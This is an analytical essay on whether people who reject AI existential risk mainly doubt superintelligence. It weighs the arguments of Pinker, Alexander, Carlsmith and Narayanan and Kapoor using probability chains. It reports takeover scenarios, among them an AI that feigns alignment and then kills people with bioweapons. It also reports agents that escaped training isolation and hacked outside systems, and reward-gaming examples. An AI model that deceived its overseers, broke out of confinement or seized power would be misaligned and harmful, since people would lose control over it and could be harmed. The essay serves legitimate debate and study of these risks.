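# Do people who reject AI existential risk mainly doubt superintelligence, and what could change their minds?

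## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some prominent researchers take it seriously. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI unit, said the same year that the world needs a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for AI. Other researchers think the risk is tiny or the case for it is unsound. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has called the idea that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects these and other statements from both camps.

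One explanation of the disagreement is that sceptics do not expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. If so, the dispute is mostly about technology, and progress in AI should shrink it. But someone can expect superintelligence and still reject a later step in the argument for existential risk, and more capable AI may do little to change that person's mind.

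Authors define "existential" differently. Swoboda and colleagues mean extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also count a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count AI merely holding political power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts any event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation. So two people who expect the same things to happen can give different probabilities of an existential catastrophe.

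### The case as a chain

The usual argument has five steps. Superintelligence is possible; it arrives within the period considered; it has goals that conflict with ours; people fail to correct it; and it is able to prevail. Each step takes the earlier ones as given, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(possible) × P(arrives, if possible) × P(goals conflict, if it arrives) × P(no correction, if goals conflict) × P(prevails, if nobody corrects it)

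Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of each step in a similar chain, with 2070 as the deadline. He gave 65% to powerful planning systems becoming feasible and 80% to strong incentives to build them. He gave 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy, and 65% to some deployed systems seeking power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. He gave 40% to this growing into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, and 95% to that outcome being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 5%. A year later he raised his estimate to above 10%, and his low and high inputs gave a range of 1% to 40%.

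His first premise requires less than superintelligence. It covers systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, and that make plans with a reasonably accurate picture of what power would get them. Many writers expect superintelligence to follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at about human level or above across most cognitive work. They reason that once AI can do AI research, each improvement will speed up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

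The step about goals concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that alignment matters more as AI systems become more capable and widely used. Small failures of alignment are easy to find. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, retells the case of an agent whose designers rewarded it for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and which learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys became plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

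Neither agent was seeking power, but the hypothesis of instrumental convergence links such slips to catastrophe. It holds that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee and one whose goal is to make paperclips both fail if someone turns them off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added a companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goals, including kindness.

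Thorstad thinks defenders of this step have proved less than they need to. Power would help many agents reach their goals, but he argues that it does not follow that they would pursue it. Money would help him too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And an agent that pursues some power need not pursue so much that it permanently disempowers humanity. The argument requires that agents would go that far, and he finds that neither the leading informal arguments nor the leading mathematical theorem establishes this.

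Tarsney partly defends instrumental convergence. He models an agent that maximises expected utility, with final goals drawn at random, and shows that power is useful to most such agents. He also shows that in many situations no notion of power ranks all the agent's options, so convergence often predicts little about what the agent will do. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence is the obvious candidate, so the answer to the first steps of the chain can affect the answer to the third.

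Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, challenges the same step in a different way. She starts from the premise "if superhuman AI systems are built" and looks for gaps in the argument that follows. She suggests that perfect alignment may be unnecessary, since humans also differ in their values, and that an AI that learns values from examples may get close enough, just as image generators trained on faces usually include the nose. She concedes that nobody knows how close is close enough.

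Carlsmith expects early failures to act as warnings that prompt correction. Companies would recall products, governments would pass laws, and states might sign treaties, much as accidents slowed nuclear power in some countries. But he also thinks correction could fail. Capabilities might rise too quickly, careful developers might lose out to competitors, or a system might behave well until an open grab for power was worth the risk. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a popular argument that people will have many chances to intervene, from declining to build a dangerous system to switching it off. They doubt that people could still intervene successfully once a superintelligence exists, because by definition it would plan and persuade better than the people trying to switch it off.

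The remaining question is whether AI would prevail over humans. Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of ending human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that even if AI is highly intelligent and oversight fails, one still has to explain how a permanent catastrophe would happen.

The steps can also go in another order. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a tree that branches first on whether transformative AI arrives, then on whether it takes over, and only then on whether its goals match ours, so a takeover can turn out well. The probability of misalignment given takeover is not the same as the probability given arrival, so comparisons between forecasters have to account for which one each forecaster estimated.

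Some routes to catastrophe avoid the chain and would remain possible even if superintelligence were proved impossible. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which millions of human-level AIs control weapons systems and large parts of the economy, and the danger comes from their numbers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts sudden takeover with an "accumulative" path, in which AI gradually erodes economic and political structures until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Terrorists might also misuse AI to make weapons.

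### Five doubts that sound alike

"I don't believe in superintelligence" can mean at least five things.

Doubting superintelligence can mean thinking the idea is incoherent. Intelligence may be a bundle of abilities, such as learning, reasoning and creativity, with no common scale on which one mind could rank far above another. Cappelen and colleagues describe this worry and Bostrom's reply that we can at least make sense of a mind that thinks ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster. The psychologist Steven Pinker directs much of his criticism at the idea of superintelligence itself.

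Others may find the idea of superintelligence clear but think no system could ever achieve it, because of limits on computation or on how far a system can improve itself. Carlsmith responds by pointing to the brain's constraints. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and has neurons that fire at most some hundreds of times a second. Computers escape most of those constraints. There may well be limits, but Yampolskiy (2021) observes in *AI Risk Skepticism* that they are no obstacle if they lie above the human level.

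A narrower doubt is about current methods. One respondent to the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that scaling up language models will not produce the planning abilities that AGI needs, and others have predicted a shortage of human-written text to train on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these objections, which concern only one way of building AGI, may matter for the next few decades but much less for the next few millennia.

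Timing is another separate question. A person who expects superintelligence in 2300 will give a very low probability of an AI catastrophe before 2100, but perhaps a high one over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider. Asking such a person about "AI risk" without giving a date can cause confusion.

Finally, some people doubt only the danger. Mitchell said in 2024 that if we did develop a superintelligent system, she did not believe it would fail to care about our values. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that evolution gave humans their drive to control resources and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. Neither argument depends on superintelligence being impossible or far away.

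The difference affects what evidence could change someone's mind. A new model that beat every expert at mathematics would be strong evidence against the view that current methods can't advance much further, but almost no evidence against LeCun's argument that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate.

### What "mainly" could mean

The claim that sceptics *mainly* doubt superintelligence could mean that this doubt is the reason they give most often, that it explains most of the gap between their probability estimates and those of concerned people, or that removing it would change their conclusion.

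One could test the first reading by counting reasons, starting with Yampolskiy's classification. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, sorts objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Of his 35 named entries, only about six concern whether very capable AI will exist, even if one counts "Too Far" and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" alongside "Superintelligence is Impossible". Most of the others concern what it would do, whether we could stop it, or whether something else deserves attention first. He says that people who think superintelligence impossible usually still give it a small probability and typically agree that it could do harm if it existed. But he lists arguments without counting the people who hold them, and he is not neutral, since he likens some sceptics to climate change deniers.

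None of the three arguments that Swoboda and colleagues judge most popular in the media relies on the premise that superintelligence is impossible. The arguments are that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, that human failings are the real source of danger, and that people will have chances to intervene. This evidence too comes from a selection of arguments, not a count of sceptics.

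The reasons people give in public may also serve other purposes. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk whose work Yampolskiy draws on, distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim. Baum warned in 2018 that AI companies with profits to protect could copy the tobacco industry, which promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. Academics might play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding from another cycle of hype and disappointment. At the time Baum saw only hints of either, and he took no position on whether the sceptics were right. Companies could equally profess concern to look responsible, so Baum's warning doesn't justify dismissing an argument because of who makes it. But because public statements can have these motives, a tally of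 them is weak evidence about private reasons.

The other two readings need numbers. Take two invented sceptics, and fold the possibility of superintelligence and its arrival into a single step.

| | Superintelligence arrives in time | Its goals conflict with ours | People fail to correct it | It prevails | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if superintelligence is granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09% | 0.1% |
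| Sceptic B | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1% | 25% |

A and B have almost the same overall estimate of the risk, and both could honestly tell an interviewer that the scenario is too speculative. But if they became certain of superintelligence, setting the first number to 1, A's estimate would hardly change, while B would become very worried. So only B mainly doubts superintelligence in the sense that matters for changing minds.

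Comparing A and B with a concerned person shows which steps explain the gap. If that person gives the steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, their overall estimate is about 23%. This is roughly 250 times A's figure, entirely because of the later steps, and 225 times B's, entirely because of the first step.

Real people will often doubt both the arrival of superintelligence and the other steps. Suppose Sceptic C gives the four steps probabilities of 0.05, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.135%. The concerned person's figure is 168 times as high, about the same ratio as between the 20% and 0.12% that two camps of forecasters gave in an eight-week exercise. Disagreement over whether superintelligence will arrive contributes a factor of 18, and disagreement over the other steps contributes a factor of about 9. On a logarithmic scale, the natural one for quantities that multiply, the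 disagreement over superintelligence therefore accounts for 56% of the gap. Yet if C became certain that superintelligence would arrive, C's estimate would rise only to 2.7%. Some people would call that alarming and others would still call it low, so the second and third readings of the claim can give different answers for the same person.

Carlsmith's own estimate shows how much the later steps can matter even to someone who is worried. If his first premise were certain, his original 5% would rise to only about 8%. Cappelen and colleagues give a more extreme example, based on four things that might save us rather than steps towards disaster: a technical barrier, a ban on research, alignment, or the ability to detect and disable dangerous systems. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance, assuming the previous ones have failed, puts the chance of destruction at one in 10,000. Without the technical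 barrier, that optimist would still put it at one in 1,000, much like Sceptic A.

A good test is to ask sceptics how likely catastrophe would be if superintelligence arrived, though their answers may be unreliable. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and that a long list of premises may lower the product of their probabilities because people hesitate to give any one premise a very high probability. Sceptic B, who gives superintelligence a 1-in-250 chance, may never have thought hard about the later steps, so the 25% could fall sharply on reflection. Sceptic A may have given low numbers because they were picturing AI only a little better than today's, in which case the numbers should rise once they assume a true superintelligence. The question therefore has to specify the system, the date and the outcome, and should ask for reasons.

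## Steven Pinker: doubt about superintelligence itself

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, is about the best example for the claim that people who reject AI existential risk mainly doubt superintelligence, because he doubts that the idea makes sense. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, calling formal debates a spectator sport, and put his case in writing. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. Alexander replied with an open letter, and Pinker answered at much greater length in November.

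Pinker's answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with a scenario from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe alignment is solved. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because humans have become an impediment. According to Pinker, Alexander has put the probability that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. The scenario contains every step of the chain from possibility to catastrophe, so a critic can attack it at several points.

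### Is intelligence one quantity?

Alexander addresses the four arguments in Pinker's letter in order. In the first, Pinker objects that doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals to dull humans to smart humans to AI, and ends in a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He also thinks it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment rather than by thought alone.

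He had developed this view in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson published as *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022). Pinker defined intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment. On that definition there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and the best automated driver need not be any good at babysitting. He expected engineers to keep making better gadgets, none of which would be a superintelligence. A sympathetic commentary, New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), connects this view with Pinker's research on regular and irregular verbs, which examines mechanisms in detail. Someone who has spent years studying how a mind produces "went" instead of "goed" will want to know how a superintelligence would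 do what people predict.

Alexander thinks he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He says that GPT-6, from OpenAI's series of language models, is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that the series will at some point pass human intelligence. He compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that machines can never be larger than humans. Size supposedly isn't a single quantity, because a snake is long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing inside. But a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. Alexander argues that words like "bigger" and "smarter" can be vague in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones.

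Alexander also offers evidence that something like a single scale exists. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of general capability based on a similar idea.

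This evidence is weaker than the cruise ship example. A newer model usually has more training data, more computing power and better training methods than an older one, so all its scores would tend to rise together even if the underlying skills were separate. And a factor that summarises the models built so far can't be used to work out how far the scale extends. Pinker accepted in 2022 that *g* is a meaningful statistic, but compared it to horsepower, which doesn't explain how a car moves. That is a fair answer to anyone who uses *g* to explain intelligence, but a weaker answer to Alexander, because a car with ten times the horsepower will still usually win a race.

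Alexander agrees that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to expect that to happen here, or just below the human level. This alone doesn't show that the ceiling is higher, but Carlsmith's list of the brain's physical constraints gives some reason to think it is. Alexander has a similar answer to the observation that today's models are "spiky", better than humans at many things and worse at others. If they keep improving, they should eventually pass humans even at the things they do relatively badly.

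Pinker's point about observation is harder to dismiss, and comparing GPT models doesn't answer it. If two theories fit all the existing data, even a perfect reasoner needs a new experiment to choose between them. Some experiments are slow however fast the experimenter thinks, because cells take time to divide and people take time to react. A milder version of the argument is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Hanania and Pinker discussed this idea by email in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*.

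But Pinker's point about the need for experiments rules out only omniscience. The argument for existential risk doesn't require omniscience, just AI that far exceeds the best humans, who also have to learn by observation. A system could exceed them by learning more from each experiment, running more experiments at once, or making better use of what people have already written down.

### Pinker's predictions and what happened

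Alexander also claims that Pinker has been wrong about this before, and that at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019 Pinker seems to have thought it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 stumbled over questions like how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. In 2022 Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

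Pinker's words are somewhat more cautious than Alexander's summary. He doubts *exponential* improvement, but he expects ever better gadgets, which implies that he expects AI to progress. He also conceded in the 2022 exchange that language models had already refuted his intuitions about what a large network could do. Still, Aaronson recalls that Pinker, Marcus and two others in the discussion were on the whole more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson himself and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. The blunders that Alexander lists turned out to be temporary.

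Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's Chinese report on the open letter, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He also had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly.

This history counts against his theory as well as his forecasts. If intelligence is a set of separate mechanisms, more training on text should improve some skills and leave many others unchanged. Instead, as Alexander says, the models that got better at translation also got better at sonnets, forecasting political events and long-term planning, often without specific training in those skills. This suggests that the skills are less separate than Pinker thought, though it doesn't prove that intelligence is one quantity.

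The strongest recent results are in mathematics. Alexander reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found by working with its Claude model. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, reacted by writing that "superintelligence is arriving". Anyone who doubted that current methods could ever produce original work at the highest level should now give up that doubt.

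Pinker's conceptual objection does not commit him to that doubt, and part of the objection survives. Mathematicians can prove theorems and check them without experiments or new facts about the physical world, so the need for observation should limit an AI least in mathematics. Success there is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an AI could master politics or design a pathogen that works the first time. Better evidence would come from fields where data are scarce and experiments are slow. If AI systems in those fields reached correct conclusions from far fewer trials than human experts require, the need for observation would seem to offer much less protection.

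Pinker could also accept all these results and attribute them to better gadgets. No list of successes would refute him, because each is a success at a particular task. But his objection would then be less reassuring. Carlsmith's first premise requires only that systems beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, whether or not those skills lie on one scale. If a company combined several gadgets, each superhuman at one of these tasks, the result could be dangerous even if it weren't a superintelligence in Pinker's sense.

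### If superintelligence arrives anyway

If Pinker became certain that superintelligence was coming, most of his first argument would no longer apply. The need for experiments would remain, but as a reason to doubt that the machine could prevail. The attack in "AI 2027" depends on a dozen pathogens spreading unnoticed through major cities and killing nearly everyone on a signal. An AI couldn't be sure such a plan would work without trials, which take time and might reveal the plan. This makes a sudden and complete victory less likely, but it does less to rule out an AI that gathers knowledge for years while people trust it, as the AI in the scenario does.

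The rest of Pinker's case concerns what a capable machine would want and how people would handle it. He argues that people who predict doom confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he had explained that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the ends come from elsewhere. Like LeCun, he traces the human taste for power to evolution and thinks engineers don't have to build it into a machine. This argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is, so it passes the removal test.

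Pinker mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers who commented on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* objected that instrumental convergence requires only a goal that power would serve, not a lust for power. Their objection is fair, but it leaves open how far an agent with such a goal would go, which is the gap Thorstad found in the argument from instrumental convergence. Tarsney found that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, so Pinker's argument about dominance would be weakest if he granted superintelligence.

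Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate a swarm of its agents from one another during training, but they found ways to communicate. They got out of their environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and some of OpenAI's own systems. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, stresses that the agents were single-minded about completing a task and didn't need malice to do this. The incident shows that AI agents can break into other people's computers without wanting power, but it is not evidence that these agents would have gone on to seek lasting control over anyone.

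Pinker also objects to the assumption, in stories like the paperclip one, that an AI would madly pursue a single goal. In *Enlightenment Now* he ridiculed the idea of an AI brilliant enough to outwit humanity but foolish enough to misread a simple instruction, and he counted the ability to weigh conflicting goals as part of intelligence. This objection is hard to reconcile with his argument about dominance. A superintelligent machine would understand better what people meant, which seems to support him, but if goals come from outside intelligence, as that argument holds, the machine could understand our wishes perfectly and give them no weight. It could also balance its own goals skillfully even if none of them included human survival.

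Pinker can answer that engineers would supply the missing goals, but Alexander doubts they would succeed. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards points to both men, attributes to Alexander the view that machines can acquire goals their builders never intended, by generalising wrongly or finding shortcuts to rewards. The agents that hid tomatoes and hoarded keys are small examples. So the argument about single goals, too, depends on the quality of the engineering.

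Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and recommends careful safety engineering based on independent oversight, accountability and human control. According to Robbins, he is also reassured that AI relies on chips and electricity that humans supply. Alexander replies that people will hand that power over. This part of Pinker's case survives the removal test in a weaker form. Engineers usually make technology safe by testing it, watching it fail and fixing it, which works less well if the system can recognise a test or if one failure is enough to end the process. The July incident is also discouraging, because OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face informed it. Pinker could answer that the company was careless and that the incident shows the need for the oversight he proposes. That seems right, but then the risk is low only if people adopt his proposal.

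Pinker's surviving arguments give good reasons to think that superintelligence would not automatically lead to catastrophe, but they don't justify his stronger claim, "preposterous". To keep the risk near one in 1,000 while granting superintelligence, he would need probabilities like Sceptic A's, about 10% for each later step. His arguments about dominance, single goals and engineering don't show that the probabilities are that low. He is also unlikely to offer estimates of his own, since Robbins quotes him as dismissing Alexander's as "moods with decimal points". He could fairly add that his opponents' numbers have no better foundation, but if nobody can estimate these probabilities, he can't know that they are tiny.

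Pinker's case only partly supports the claim that people who reject AI existential risk mainly doubt superintelligence. Doubt about superintelligence is the first reason he gives, and his attack on the concept is unusually thorough, but he has other reasons too. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) quotes him complaining of a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another", which suggests that he rejects several steps in the argument. The description of his November 2026 podcast interview, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), lists the meaning of "superintelligence" alongside two other questions, whether intelligence brings a desire for power and where the estimates of extinction come from.

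Pinker's history is a rough version of the removal test. He has said that language models have become far more capable than he expected, yet he still finds the doom scenarios preposterous. That may be partly because he regards the models as impressive gadgets and hasn't granted superintelligence. Still, his reaction suggests that another impressive model would do little to change his mind. He might be more troubled by a well-tested system, built by careful engineers and given several sensible goals, that still acted to prevent people from correcting it.

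### The argument from motive

Other people doubt superintelligence because of who is predicting it. In September 2026 a young researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that his former employers were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx was unimpressed, and thinks the story of a superintelligence that turns on its makers sounds like a science fiction film. Marx warns against trusting the industry's account of where the technology is going. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues similarly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, and blames the eccentric aims of a small group of companies.

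Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* adds that technology companies have spent years cultivating the myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. It argues that the enthusiasts and the doomers are closer than they look, because both proclaim the product's awesome power. Such claims have commercial appeal, since a company that warns that its next model may outthink humanity is also telling investors how valuable that model could be.

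All this could be true and superintelligence could still be on the way. A motive explains why someone makes a statement, and people with something to sell are sometimes right. What a motive affects is how much their *saying* it should count as evidence. In terms of probability:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning, if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning, if it isn't)

Suppose someone starts with a 5% probability that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. If companies are twice as likely to issue warnings when the danger is real, the odds become 2 to 19 and the probability rises to about 9.5%. If they would issue the same warnings either way, the probability stays at 5%. Complete cynicism about the companies is therefore a reason to ignore their warnings, but not to go below 5%, unless companies are *more* likely to warn when there is no danger.

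The people in this debate also have different motives. Singal notes that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has more reason than almost anyone to play down the danger, and critics of the doomers cite him as a voice of calm. Coxon gave up his job. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown after Coxon's resignation, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed. It would be odd for a company that was merely advertising to want a slowdown, although a slowdown could also protect the leading firms from newer rivals. Nick Bostrom had also already set out the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, years before anyone was selling chatbots like today's.

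Distrust of the industry does have legitimate uses. It is a reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check, and to hear from critics whom the news tends to ignore. It can help explain why the public is talking about superintelligence this year rather than some other harm. It is also a good reason not to let the companies write their own safety rules, whether or not the danger is real.

Comparing superintelligence to science fiction is a separate argument, which writers can make without mentioning motive. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls the runaway machine a trope, but argues mainly from the technology and its likely effects. It suggests that a sentence saying AI could "destroy humanity" becomes much more plausible if you change it to "save humanity", since AI could help with vaccines, asteroids or climate change. Those benefits are a reason to want advanced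 AI, but they don't show that it would be safe, because the same system could be capable of both saving and destroying humanity.

Someone whose only reason for doubt was distrust of the companies would fit the claim better than Pinker does. If superintelligence arrived, that person would have no argument left about its goals or about whether people could control it. Marx may well have further reasons, but the argument about the companies' motives doesn't address either question. Evidence of new capabilities ought to sway such a person a great deal, provided that it doesn't rest on the companies' word alone. A published proof is useful here because mathematicians who distrust Anthropic can check it line by line, which they can't do with a company's description of an unreleased model.

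## AI as Normal Technology: powerful AI without the catastrophe

A proof like that would matter much less to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, because their reasons for calm don't depend on AI progress slowing down. In April 2025 they published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, with people still in charge of it. Five months later they wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) because many readers had misunderstood them. Some had apparently warmed to the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change whether readers agree with them.

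### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject superintelligence, at least as people usually imagine it. In the essay they call it "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and in the guide they list as a basic premise that it is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Like Pinker, they doubt that minds fall on a single scale of intelligence. But they think power matters more, and they define it as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today can do far more than their distant ancestors because they have better tools, and AI is another tool. So Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent.

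Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that an AI could become superintelligent by improving itself. They think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them. They therefore say little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This surprised Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and treats self-improvement as a crux, a question whose answer would change his view. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is not a crux for them. It is at least a partial one, though, because they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

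To make their view of human ability testable, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The trained people may work in teams and use simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor think chance limits accuracy in such tasks, and that good human teams are already close to that limit.

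In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI 2027 team responded that they see no reason to put the limit on forecasting ability at the human level, a point Alexander later made to Pinker. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. By 2010 the obvious choice would have been individual superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and after that, teams of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is their own point, since human ability isn't fixed and better data, training and AI tools will improve the human teams too.

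Earlier forecasting records turned out not to be the limit, but that doesn't show how much more forecasting can improve, and the AI Futures Project admits that it may not be much. The comparison itself seems to me the weaker part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

People with AI are stronger than the AI alone only if the AI works for them, and whether it will is in dispute. The prediction about persuasion covers only getting people to act against their own interests, so an AI that wins debates or changes political opinions wouldn't refute it. But an AI seeking influence could also gain it without that kind of persuasion, by offering people things they want.

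### Limits on speed

The essay separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. People and organisations then have to adopt the products. Narayanan's slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide this last stage into early adoption and later adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit.

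Research is limited partly by fashion. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and have now spent most of a decade on one design, the transformer. The essay refers to a study of more than a billion citations, which found that it is harder for new ideas to catch on in fields that publish more papers.

AI products take time to develop because mistakes in the real world can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, with better driving producing better data, but this took more than two decades because early versions weren't safe enough to put on the roads in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever AI has to go beyond what humans already know, since testing drugs or economic policies means experimenting on people.

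Adoption can be even slower. "AI as Normal Technology" cites a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

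The AI Futures Project thinks this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two surveys evidently counted different things, and neither figure shows how far the doctors relied on the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor used to dismiss the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a bias. They now accept that it has a real cause, which is that companies can release a new capability to everyone at once, but they still think this has made adoption only slightly faster.

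A more serious objection is that AI companies can use their own models for research immediately, without waiting for hospitals to adopt them. The AI Futures Project expects this to start a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. It also doubts that learning from the real world has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may only show how inefficiently current machines use data. One reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles wasn't convinced, because beginners steer correctly using a counterintuitive movement that nobody teaches them. To that reader, this suggests that some of the training happened in advance, through evolution.

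Even so, the limits on adoption protect much less against a system that improves inside a company than against a bad medical product. They may protect even less against a system that an army decides to use, and the essay explicitly leaves out military AI.

### Control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about safety and speed are largely separate, and they say a reader can accept one without the other. They believe that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They have in mind ordinary engineering, in which auditors test a system before its release, monitors call in a human when it behaves unexpectedly, and the system gets no more access than its task requires. To protect people from fraudulent emails, for example, they would rely more on spam filters and browser warnings than on a model that refuses to write them.

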